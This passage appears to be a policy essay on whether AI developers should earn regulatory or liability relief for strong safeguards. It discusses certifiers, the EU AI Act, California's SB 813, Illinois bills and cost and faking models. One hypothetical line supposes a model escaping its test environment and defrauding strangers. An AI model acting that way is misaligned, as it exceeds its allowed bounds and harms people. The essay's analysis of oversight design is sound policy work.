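Governments short of technical staff may leave the checking of safeguards to private certifiers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the legal research group LawAI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay these certifiers under the leading American proposals. A certifier that refuses to certify a developer risks losing its business to a more lenient one. Each certifier therefore has a reason to require slightly less than its rivals, and none gains by staying strict unless customers or courts value its stricter certificate more.

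This objection concerns who picks the certifier, and it applies with or without credit. LawAI also criticizes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Developers would have to pass an audit under that bill, so they would prefer a lenient auditor even without credit. Credit would strengthen that preference by adding a reward. A legislator could answer the objection by having the regulator assign certifiers, pay them from a common fund and recheck a sample of their work.

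LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. Insurers could also charge less to developers with better safeguards, which would be a private form of graded credit that leaves every public duty in force. But insurers also compete for customers, and one that expects large losses to be rare may underprice the risk for years before it pays for the mistake.

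Governments that want AI companies to invest in their territory might also compete by offering easier credit for safeguards than their neighbours. EU law leaves little room for this. The Commission has the exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so one member state cannot undercut another. The duties also cover any provider that places a model on the EU market, so a developer cannot escape them by moving abroad unless it gives up its European customers. American states have more room to compete. Connecticut has created a pilot under which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations, and Virginia has directed a commission to study the idea. A state can write a strict scheme and refuse to recognise certificates from elsewhere, but it cannot control what other states offer, so the worry about competition between states would remain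 even if each designed its own scheme well.

### Duties that reveal failing safeguards

A regulator that lifts a duty may also lose the information that would have shown it was wrong to do so. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers in the systemic-risk class send the AI Office notifications and reports of serious incidents, and the Code of Practice adds a safety framework and a report on each model. The office can also demand documents that show compliance with the basic duties in Article 53 and the extra duties in Article 55. Lawfare calls this power "the foundation of the enforcement architecture".

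If good safeguards removed a model from the systemic-risk class, Article 55 would no longer apply to it. The AI Office would lose its basis for demanding proof of adversarial testing, security or incident reporting, though it could still ask for the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. According to the European Commission, open-source providers may be exempt from keeping even that documentation unless their model is in the systemic-risk class. For an open-source model removed from the class, the office could therefore have little more than a copyright policy and a summary of training data.

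The delay could lead to more attacks. Take the earlier example of a model that would enable 20 serious attacks a year without safeguards, and suppose that attackers find a way past its filters, which then stop 50% of attacks instead of 90%. The expected number of attacks rises from 2 a year to 10. If incident reports alert the regulator within a month and the developer fixes the problem at once, the public suffers less than one extra attack on average. If the regulator finds out only at an annual review, which is six months away on average, the public suffers four extra attacks. A careful firm might notice the problem and fix it unprompted, but the regulator cannot be sure that every firm with credit is careful.

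The obvious remedy is to require developers to keep notifying regulators, whatever credit they earn. The AI Act already does something similar. According to Mondaq, providers can avoid the "high-risk" label for some AI systems, such as those that only prepare material for a human decision, but must still register them in a database. A credit scheme for models could likewise preserve notifications, incident reports and the regulator's right to demand documents and run its own tests. Regulators need these to learn of failures that would justify revoking a developer's credit.

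Keeping those duties makes the reward smaller. Developers could still save on duplicate audits and the length of their reports, but it is harder to decide whether to reduce adversarial testing. Developers would like to cut this duty more than most because it takes skilled staff and computing time, but it is one of the best ways to discover that a safeguard has stopped working. Halving the number of scheduled tests roughly doubles how long a failure goes unnoticed if only testing can reveal it. The worry about unnoticed failures is therefore a decisive objection to release from the class under the AI Act as it stands, because release would end all of these duties together. It is almost no objection to lower fines for a developer that keeps testing and reporting.

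### An advantage for large firms

Credit might also favour the biggest developers, however careful the smaller ones are, because much of the cost of earning it would be fixed. A developer needs outside testers, an auditor, secure ways to share evidence and lawyers to prepare the application, and a firm with six models doesn't need six times as much of each.

Let F be the yearly cost of proving good safeguards, r the saving in duties for each model and n the number of models. A developer gains from applying only if

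n × r > F.

If proving its safeguards work costs a developer €3 million and the lighter duties save €1 million per model, a developer with six models gains €3 million by applying. A developer with one model would lose €2 million, so it doesn't apply, even if its safeguards are just as good. The larger firm then has lighter duties than its smaller rival for the same level of care. This result depends on the assumed costs, and the gap would disappear if proof cost less than €1 million.

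Quinn Emanuel says that many models above the threshold are much smaller than the best-known ones, and that rising compliance costs are making it harder for their developers to compete. As training runs grow, more small developers will face the same duties. Large firms could also influence what counts as a good safeguard. If assessors based their standards on the practices of the leading laboratories, those laboratories would earn relief without improving anything, and a small developer that protected its model in a cheaper way might get none.

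Graded credit would help small developers somewhat, because they could submit modest evidence for partial relief. Credit based on residual risk could help them more, since a weaker model may pose little risk even with ordinary safeguards. Uniform duties also have fixed costs, so the present law already favours large firms. Credit widens the gap only when proof is worth its cost to large firms but not to small ones. Whether that should count against credit depends partly on how much legislators value competition, which is a different goal from safety.

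A regulator could close most of the gap by testing any applicant's safeguards for free. But its testers would spend their time on the developers that applied for relief, many of which would be among the best protected. The accuracy argument for credit implies that testers should focus on the worst protected developers instead.

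## Legal rewards that leave the safety obligations in place

Lawmakers could reward good safeguards while keeping every safety duty in force, most obviously by protecting careful developers in court. Castell would still have to test its models and report incidents, but if a criminal misused one of the models and a victim sued, Castell would have a better defence than a rival without a certificate. Because the regulator would still receive incident reports, a mistaken certificate would do less damage than if it also lifted the safety duties. How much less depends on the strength of the protection, which in American bills has ranged from near-complete immunity to a clause that merely makes an audit relevant evidence.

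### How Ball's scheme works

Ball sets out this kind of exchange in the most detail. Under his 2025 proposal:

1. A legislature authorises a government commission to license private bodies, which must have technical and legal credibility and be independent of the AI industry.
2. Each private body publishes technical standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants to join picks a body, which certifies it against those standards and audits it every year.
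4. Certification protects the developer from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. Tort is the branch of law under which injured people claim compensation.
5. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The private body can also withdraw it for non-compliance.
6. The commission audits and relicenses the private bodies, and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

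Even with this protection, certified developers would have to obey civil-rights, consumer-protection and environmental law, and they would be liable for harm from their own use of AI. If a model escaped from a developer's test environment and defrauded strangers, the victims could sue. But if Reedham were certified and a customer used its model for fraud, Reedham would be protected from a claim that its filters were careless, unless the carelessness amounted to gross negligence.

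Ball would limit the commission too. It could investigate private bodies and revoke their licences but would have no broad power to make rules. If legislators also wanted certifiers to check for algorithmic bias, he would have them protect developers from civil-rights claims, so that each new demand came with a matching benefit.

Revoking a certifier's licence removes protection from all its clients. In Ball's example, companies A and B both choose the most lenient certifier, B's model causes a major harm, and A loses its protection along with B. This gives A a reason to avoid lax certifiers. Ball admits that revocation is a "blunt instrument", and a commission may hesitate to use it if four careful developers would lose protection because their certifier failed to control a fifth. Clients who expect the commission to hesitate have less reason to avoid a lax certifier.

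A certified developer would keep all its existing obligations and also have to meet the certifier's standards and undergo a yearly audit. An uncertified rival would have neither the extra work nor the protection. Ball's proposal is therefore nearly the reverse of release from designation under the AI Act, which would reduce the obligations of a developer with good safeguards.

### Why the reward is protection from lawsuits

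Ball accepts that American tort law probably already applies to AI developers for some harms, but he objects to lawsuits over customers' misuse. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks advanced AI will be a platform of the same kind. He imagines a world of ape-like people in which someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, fences it off and sells the water. If the seller were liable for everything customers did with their intelligence, nobody would stay in the business for long. Courts usually ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and Ball finds it hard to name a misuse of intelligence that is not foreseeable.

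Ball also has practical objections. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first standards for AI, in whatever order cases arrived. Claimants tend to pursue the richest company involved, regardless of who is most to blame. Ball expects that a victim of Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that ran partly on an Anthropic model, would have found Anthropic the easiest target. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries.

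Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee took the opposite view in *SB 813* (2025), their analysis of a similar bill. They argued that companies test their products and keep watching for new dangers because they risk being sued. A certified developer with immunity would have little economic reason to do more than its certifier required. The staff also warned about companies that deploy certified models. If such a company were liable only for intentional misconduct, it would do best not to look for dangers, because it is hard to prove that a company that has not looked intended harm.

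The two sides disagree about how closely lawsuits track carelessness. If verdicts were close to random, lawsuits would deter little, and legislators would lose little by trading them for audits and standards. If courts usually found against the careless firm, the threat of a lawsuit would already do part of a certifier's job. In that case, protection would also be worth more to Reedham than to Castell, because Reedham would have more lawsuits to lose, and the reward would attract the firms that a certifier ought to turn away. Ball's evidence of uneven awards and high legal costs shows that the system is noisy and expensive, but careless firms could still lose more often than careful ones.

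### Fathom's version

LawAI credits Fathom with turning Ball's idea into model legislation built around independent verification organisations. Ball would let each private body write its own standards, and lawmakers would set targets, such as a maximum number of incidents, once they had data. In the version that Fathom promotes, which is also voluntary, the state sets the goals from the start, so the certifier has less control over what counts as success, although it still chooses how to measure it. The March 2025 text of SB 813, a California bill that Fathom sponsored, offered certified developers a legal reward close to immunity, while Fathom's own outline of its scheme offers them a presumption in their favour or supporting evidence in court.

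Fathom has an interest in the outcome. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff said Fathom hoped to become a certifier under the bill it was sponsoring. Fathom told the staff that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify. Three opposing groups doubted that any other American organisation could meet the requirements.

Fathom compared IVOs to the private board that writes American accounting standards and to LEED certificates for environmentally friendly buildings, in a letter to the state senate quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Those examples show that private bodies can write standards that industries adopt. But the comparison gives little support to the legal reward, because a LEED certificate doesn't protect a builder from lawsuits by people hurt when a wall falls down.

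A law can also require verification without rewarding it. In June 2026 two members of Congress published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. It would have required large developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records, and a federal centre could have passed the findings to the Attorney General.

### From immunity to evidence

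Legal protection varies in strength, and one piece of evidence illustrates the differences. Suppose a fraud victim sues Reedham, which holds a valid certificate, and the victim has an email in which an engineer warns that nobody reads the monitoring logs.

- With immunity, the judge dismisses the claim and the email never matters.
- An affirmative defence is a set of facts that defeats a claim once the defendant proves them. If the only fact required is certification, Reedham produces its certificate and wins despite the email.
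- With a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court starts by assuming that Reedham was careful. The victim uses the email to overturn that assumption, and the case goes on.
- If certification is only evidence, the jury weighs the certificate and the email together from the start.

The labels are an imperfect guide to how much protection a company gets. An affirmative defence is close to immunity if a certificate is enough to establish it, but much weaker if the company must also prove that it repaired the fault. A presumption can give almost no protection. The victim in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption that gives way to any contrary evidence adds little to that burden. It doesn't help against a strict-liability claim, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

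Protection also moves losses from developers to victims. Let w be the share of victims' losses that they recover through the courts without certification, and v the share they recover from a certified developer. Victims as a group are no worse off only if certification multiplies the total harm by at most

(1 − w) / (1 − v).

Suppose a developer's model has a 5% chance each year of enabling a $400 million fraud, an expected harm of $20 million, and victims recover 30% of their losses on average. The developer's expected liability is $6 million a year. With immunity, victims recover nothing, so certification must reduce the expected harm by 30% to leave them as well off as before. If certification instead creates a presumption that lowers the recovery rate to 20%, a 12.5% reduction is enough. If it serves only as evidence and lowers the rate to 27%, a reduction of about 4% is enough. Stronger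 legal protection therefore requires more competent certifiers.

| Proposal or law | Protection offered | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's scheme (2025) | Immunity for users' misuse | Certification and yearly audits |
| RISE Act, US Senate bill (2025) | Immunity from some civil suits | Published documentation about the model |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026 bill) | Immunity for the largest harms | Published reports, and no intent or recklessness |
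| California SB 813, March 2025 text | Affirmative defence | Certification |
| California SB 813, May 2025 text | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Certification |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Compliance with the act |
| Connecticut's pilot (2026) | Help in court, short of a full shield | Certification by an approved IVO |
| California SB 813 as enacted (2026) | Relevant evidence | An audit to a recognised standard |

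### Congress, Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut

Senator Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve their clients. The developer would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that govern it, and would lose the protection for recklessness or fraud. The reasoning is that a well-informed professional can judge when to rely on a tool, and the client can still sue the professional. Documentation helps a careful doctor but does little for a stranger whom a criminal attacks with the same model, and the protection does not depend on whether the model's safeguards work.

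Illinois SB 3444 would go furthest in protecting developers from liability for the worst harms. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes an April 2026 Wired report that OpenAI supports the bill. It would shield developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, as long as they did not cause them intentionally or recklessly. Developers must also publish safety reports. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a cost above $100 million, according to The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*. Several policy experts told Wired that it was more extreme than bills OpenAI had backed before.

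Ball suggests that legislators who think full protection too generous could limit it to smaller harms, such as incidents below $500 million in damage, and offer only a presumption, or nothing, above that line. SB 3444 does the opposite and shields developers from liability for the largest harms. The leading developers could pay $1 billion, so the shield would remove a threat that they still have reason to take seriously, though it would arguably do little to weaken deterrence of catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. The shield also rewards safeguards poorly, because Reedham, with its well-written account of monitoring that barely happens, might qualify as easily as Castell.

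State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill on 4 February 2026, and a Senate committee had until 24 April to act on it (PPC Land, 2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a competing bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children. In May the legislature passed SB 315, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so OpenAI was willing to accept compulsory audits while also seeking a legal shield.

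Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs and loans. A court would presume that developers had taken reasonable care if they complied with the act's specific requirements. This presumption gave them certainty about how much care was enough, but no reason to do more. *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (Pozza, Scott and Lerman, 2026) reports that a new law of 14 May 2026 repealed and re-enacted the act. This happened weeks before the original duties were due to begin, so the 2024 presumption is a useful drafting model but doesn't show how courts apply one.

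Connecticut's governor signed its AI law, SB 5, in the same month. According to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the pilot will evaluate whether third parties can verify compliance with the state's AI and data privacy laws, which is a narrower job than judging whether a model is safe. LawAI expects certification to help companies in court without shielding them entirely. The law's 39 sections take effect between October 2026 and January 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, and the pilot starts on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, an audit company. A policy institute will then evaluate the pilot and make recommendations, so Connecticut can see how the approved certifiers behave before it commits to them.

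### What happened to SB 813

California's SB 813 moved down almost the whole scale in eighteen months. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025 as an unrelated bill on occupational therapists' records, and replaced its contents a month later. Under the new text, the state's attorney general would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", an early name for IVOs, to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

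The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff called this "near total immunity". In one of their examples, a company puts a certified driving system into its fleet, notices serious safety problems and deploys the cars anyway, and one kills a pedestrian, whose family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing such claims, argued that the defence was unnecessary because courts can already consider a company's compliance with good standards, and they saw no reason for victims to lose their rights if the standards were bad. Three other groups asked McNerney to remove the shield altogether.

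He agreed to a compromise. The committee amended the bill to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used reasonable care. A claimant could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The committee passed the amended bill by ten votes to none. Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025), a legislative tracker, records that the appropriations committee then held it on 23 May 2025. In its fiscal estimate, the appropriations committee had warned that the presumption could make trials more complex and raise court costs.

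The bill returned in the second year of the California session, as held bills can. A rewrite of 5 January 2026 created a state commission to designate IVOs and dropped the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses gives no reason for the change, and the fiscal section of its analysis still described the deleted presumption. The most likely reason is opposition to any liability shield. The Consumer Attorneys and the three groups that had objected to it were among the bill's listed opponents in January, but not in the lists that legislative staff compiled in July and August. Such lists can be incomplete, and no statement from McNerney confirms the reason.

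Under California's SB 813, an audit of an AI system to a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The clause on audits was added in the summer, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, attributes it only to "further stakeholder feedback". The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and it became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

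LawAI's essay on certifiers reports that SB 813 failed. Its liability shield did, but the bill is now Chapter 179 of California's statutes for 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says that the law takes effect on 1 January and calls it the first of its kind in the nation. Connecticut had already enacted its pilot, so that is true only if pilots don't count.

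The enacted clause offers a developer very little. It concerns whether an audit was carried out and does not require a good result, so a claimant could use a damaging audit as easily as the developer could use a favourable one. It is not limited to audits by IVOs. Given what the Consumer Attorneys said about existing practice, its main effect may be to stop claimants from arguing that audits are irrelevant. Even that effect must wait, because the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its requirements for IVOs.

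### Rewards within regulation

Regulators can also reward developers through the way they enforce the rules. A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice may face lower fines and can expect the AI Office to focus on whether it follows the Code. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way and, under the Commission's guidelines, may receive more requests for information. Signing therefore makes oversight more predictable and perhaps more lenient, while the duties in Article 55 stay the same.

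Under the final Code, signatories must normally bring in independent outside evaluators for a model with systemic risk, but they may skip them for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment process or reached the market before the Code was published. The developer must also understand the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The remaining conditions resemble those of the draft exemption for safely derived models, including no higher scores on relevant benchmarks and no safeguard changes that would raise the risk.

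This relief removes a step that would probably reveal little, because evaluators have often already examined a nearly identical model. A developer gains nothing from strengthening its safeguards if the new model is more capable, so the rule mostly spares companies from repeating work on smaller or older designs. The relief also depends on the reference model staying safe. If attackers have learned to defeat that model's filters since its assessment, a newer model with the same filters has the same weakness, and the comparison will not reveal it unless the developer reports the change.

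Safe harbours for self-reported faults instead reward companies for looking for problems and admitting them. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes one in the Connecticut law, which gives a company an affirmative defence if it found a violation through red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses), fixed it within 60 days and notified the attorney general. The company must also follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one published by the US standards agency NIST. The firm links these provisions to discrimination by AI systems, so they may do little for a developer worried about cyberattacks or weapons.

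The mechanism could be extended to those risks. Suppose a developer discovers a fault that would bring a $10 million penalty, and the attorney general has a one-in-ten chance of finding it unaided. If the developer repairs the fault and says nothing, its expected penalty is $1 million. Reporting the fault without protection would bring the full $10 million, so it will stay silent. With a complete defence, it gains by reporting whenever the paperwork and publicity cost less than $1 million. This reward gives companies a reason to look for dangers, unlike the immunity in the 2025 version of SB 813, which gave them a reason to avoid learning about them.

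Its weakness is that the report may become evidence. A defence against the attorney general's penalties doesn't stop victims from suing, and a company that has described its fault in writing has made their case easier. Lawmakers could keep such reports out of private lawsuits, but victims would then lose the best proof of what went wrong. A fairer compromise might protect a company only if it reports a fault before anyone is harmed.

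The EU AI Act rewards self-reporting more clearly for high-risk AI systems than for general-purpose models. When national authorities fine companies over high-risk systems, they must consider whether the company itself reported the infringement. The separate provision on fines for general-purpose models mentions commitments under the Code but not self-reporting. The Commission could still reduce a fine because a developer reported its own infringement, but the developer cannot count on it.

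### When the reward is weak

In the example of the $400 million fraud, immunity saves the developer $6 million a year, a presumption saves $2 million and mere evidence saves $0.6 million. If certification costs $1 million a year, a developer interested only in court protection would pay for it in the first two cases but not the third. Ball expected this when he discussed softer versions of his own scheme. In January 2026 TechNet, a trade association, complained that SB 813, which by then had lost its presumption, "lacks clear incentives".

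The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested that a good reputation with customers and government software buyers could be reward enough, without legal protection. California's final law does little to help developers earn that reputation. The state must publish a notice that its standards do not amount to a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system, and although IVOs assess risk, the law creates no certificate for a developer to display. Under the version that the Assembly committee considered in July, IVOs would have judged whether a system substantially exceeded the legal minimum, and the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill for giving careful developers "a credible way to show it". Legislators removed that higher tier in August, along with the commission that would have written the standards, after an estimate that the work would cost tens of millions of dollars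 a year.

A weak reward can also work as a mild threat. BSA opposed the final bill partly because juries might come to expect the audits that the law calls voluntary. Under the law, failure to meet a standard cannot by itself make a company liable, and no developer has to hire an IVO. But a claimant's lawyer could still ask why a rich company declined an audit that its competitors accepted. For a developer that expects lawsuits, avoiding that question may matter more than the credit for being audited. The pressure would grow as more competitors took part.

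Developers may also undergo audits because another law requires them. Illinois's SB 315 would require audits, as would the federal proposals. Anthropic supported SB 813 as a step towards a group of evaluators able to judge the most powerful models, and wrote that more work was needed to ensure that developers "are required to" accept independent checks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in June for compulsory testing of models above a compute threshold, along the lines of aircraft safety. If a legislature requires such checks, California's list of approved evaluators will be useful even if few developers volunteer. Four industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had told legislators that the field of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", and a legal reward does little for a developer that cannot find a competent auditor.

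## Would lighter regulation be worth enough to change what developers spend?

The investment argument works only if developers save enough to change their budgets, and the weaker forms of legal protection did not offer savings that large. Lighter duties might be worth more, but only if the duties are expensive to meet, and the few published estimates suggest that the paperwork and testing are fairly cheap.

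### What the duties cost

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs in the EU is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo that The Future Society, a non-profit, wrote while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. It covers a European Parliament draft that would have required developers to evaluate their models with outside experts, document them and run a quality-management system. The Future Society assumed that testing a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would take five extra staff three months and cost about €362,500, and that testing would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. An outside evaluation would add between €101,162 and €410,201, depending on the model's size. Documentation and quality management would add €360,000 at any size.

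| Training compute (FLOP) | Compliance cost per model | Investment needed to build the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about €0.8 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | about €1.0 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | about €1.4 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The shares are tiny partly because The Future Society counted the purchase of all the chips and a year's wages as investment. It argues that leading developers usually buy their own chips. For a smaller firm that rents them, the rental cost is a fairer comparison. Heim and Koessler put that cost at about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and €1 million is roughly a seventh of that.

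The Future Society wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, so it had a reason to estimate a low cost for compliance. But it assumed San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one, both of which raise the total. A bigger problem is that the Parliament's draft did not become law. The final duties include reporting serious incidents and securing the model's physical infrastructure, and the memo's estimate covers neither. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the only thing the EU's Code of Practice says about cost is that assessing and mitigating systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

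*Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) criticizes the state's RAISE bill, which is a different measure from Senator Lummis's federal RISE Act. Rinehart asked several chatbots to read the bill and guess how many hours a developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest first-year figure comes to $562,000. These are chatbots' guesses, but official figures may be no better. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". For one Californian rule on risk assessments, the state estimated 120 hours in the first year, while two chatbots estimated 400 to 580.

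The version of the RAISE bill that Rinehart tested required yearly outside audits. Legislators removed that requirement before the governor signed the bill. Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes later amendments that brought the law closer to California's SB 53. Both laws now mainly require developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents, so Rinehart's figures probably overstate the cost of complying with either.

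Illinois kept the outside audits in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audits begin in January 2028, and the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must also publish a redacted copy of each audit report and share the cost of running the scheme through fees. The audits apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so an audit that cost $1 million would take less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

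### Small beside budgets, and sometimes beside fines

Developers publish little about what they spend on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough count of safety staff and concluded that the investment looks like a "rounding error" beside spending on more powerful models. Her count doesn't show how much more a company would invest if safety were better rewarded. But it suggests that a large developer could double its safety staff without straining its budget, so lack of money is probably not what keeps it from hiring more.

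Suppose credit removed the whole €1 million compliance cost that The Future Society estimated for a model at 10^25 FLOP. A developer interested only in the saving would spend at most €1 million to earn it, enough to pay just over two of the memo's specialist testers for a year. A developer with six such models might spend €6 million, because many safeguards protect all its models.

The largest fines are much bigger than these savings, though not everywhere:

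| Law or bill | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10% of a model's compute cost, then 30% |
| New York RAISE bill, as Rinehart read it | 5% of compute cost, then 15% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

By the figures in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones on a model that cost $100 million to train, many times the limit in SB 53, the law that replaced it. In the EU, a 5% chance of a €60 million fine costs a developer €3 million on average, three times what it would save by escaping the paperwork on one model. As long as the AI Office can detect breaches, a developer has more reason to avoid breaching EU duties than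 to seek relief from them. American fines are so low that relief and punishment are both weak incentives.

One reason for the low costs is political. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest bills that "mirror industrial practice" became law. If legislators pass only duties that leading developers already accept, lifting those duties is worth little to the developers. To offer a valuable reward, legislators would first have to impose heavier duties, which are harder to pass than the reward.

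It is less clear how much the EU's duties add to existing practice. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the Code's safety measures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Both can be right, since a company may mention a measure in its safety policy but carry it out less thoroughly than the Code requires. Where the Code requires more, complying costs more than the 2023 memo allowed for, so relief would be worth more.

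Delay could cost a developer more than staff time. If a new model would earn $40 million a month, releasing it a week late would cost about $9 million. None of these laws makes a developer wait for official approval, so it would lose that money only if the required tests or reports weren't ready in time.

AI may also reduce the value of lighter regulation. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will cheaply run safety evaluations, compile transparency reports and answer regulators' letters. These systems could not take over physical security or shorten a fixed waiting period. If the prediction is right, relief from reporting duties will be worth less each year, and only relief from physical work and delay will keep its value.

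### Three developers and one reward

Suppose, generously, that relief is worth $8 million to each of three developers, and that each can earn it by meeting a fixed standard. Developer A already meets the standard, B would need $6 million of new safeguards, and C would need $40 million. A applies and receives $8 million of relief for work it had already done. B spends $6 million and comes out $2 million ahead. C does not apply. The scheme provides $16 million of relief and produces $6 million of new spending.

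Economists use "additionality" to mean the share of rewarded behaviour that would not have happened without the reward. Here it is one half, because only one of the two rewarded developers changed what it did. A larger reward wouldn't improve the bargain much. Relief would have to be worth just over $40 million for each developer to draw in C, or about $120 million in total for $46 million of new spending.

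Pass/fail credit also gives none of the three developers a reason to exceed the standard, but graded credit does. Suppose the standard was to block 90% of test attacks, and the regulator now grants $0.4 million of relief for each percentage point above 70%. A starts at 90%, while B and C start at 70%. Each developer keeps improving as long as the next point costs less than $0.4 million.

- A can gain three more points for $0.3 million each, after which they become too expensive.
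- B pays $0.3 million for each point up to 90%, and $0.5 million after that.
- C pays $0.2 million for each of its first five points. The other fifteen cost $2.6 million each.

| Developer | Pass/fail: new spending | Pass/fail: relief | Graded: new spending | Graded: relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $8m | $0.9m | $9.2m |
| B | $6m | $8m | $6m | $8m |
| C | $0 | $0 | $1m | $2m |
| Total | $6m | $16m | $7.9m | $19.2m |

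Graded credit gets some improvement from every developer, including C, which had the most to fix. A still collects most of its windfall. The regulator could remove the windfall by giving relief only for improvement, which would cut total relief to $11.2 million for the same spending. But developers that invested early would then receive the least relief, and a developer that expected such a scheme would benefit from delaying its safeguards until the regulator had recorded its starting point.

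### When an imitation is cheaper

So far every developer has been honest. Now let B buy an imitation for $1 million, such as a filter tuned to the assessor's known attacks, which passes the assessment with probability q. Real safeguards always pass. Honesty earns B $8 million − $6 million = $2 million, and the imitation earns it 8q − 1 on average, in millions. B therefore fakes if

8q − 1 > 2, that is, if q > 0.375.

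At q = 0.5, imitation earns B $3 million on average, so B fakes. If a failed imitation brings a fine of f million dollars, the average becomes 8q − 1 − (1 − q)f. At q = 0.5 this is 3 − 0.5f, so any fine above $2 million makes honesty more profitable. Faking is more profitable for B when q exceeds (3 + f)/(8 + f).

| Fine for a failed imitation | Faking pays B if the imitation passes more often than |
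|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| $1 million (Illinois, first violation) | 44% |
| $3 million (Illinois, later violations) | 55% |
| $15 million (close to the EU's €15 million) | 78% |

The comparison favors the regulator because it assumes that a failed imitation counts as a violation and that the regulator always imposes the maximum penalty. How often a test would catch an imitation is a separate measurement question.

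C is harder to deter than B because its honest alternative is to stay out and earn nothing. If it can buy the same imitation, it fakes whenever 8q − 1 > 0, meaning whenever the pass rate q is above 12.5%. With q at 0.5 and a $2 million fine, B behaves honestly, but C still expects to make $2 million from faking. Deterring C takes a fine above $6 million. The developer with the worst safeguards has the strongest motive to fake, because real ones would cost it the most.

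Higher fines can discourage honest firms from applying if the assessment sometimes fails them. Suppose real safeguards pass only 90% of the time and the regulator can't tell an unlucky honest firm from a cheat. At q = 0.5, the fine must now exceed $4.5 million to keep B honest. Above $12 million, B expects to lose money even if it is honest, because the one-in-ten chance of a fine outweighs its expected gain. Removing the fine would make both honest firms and cheats more willing to apply.

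### Rewarding a good record with fewer inspections

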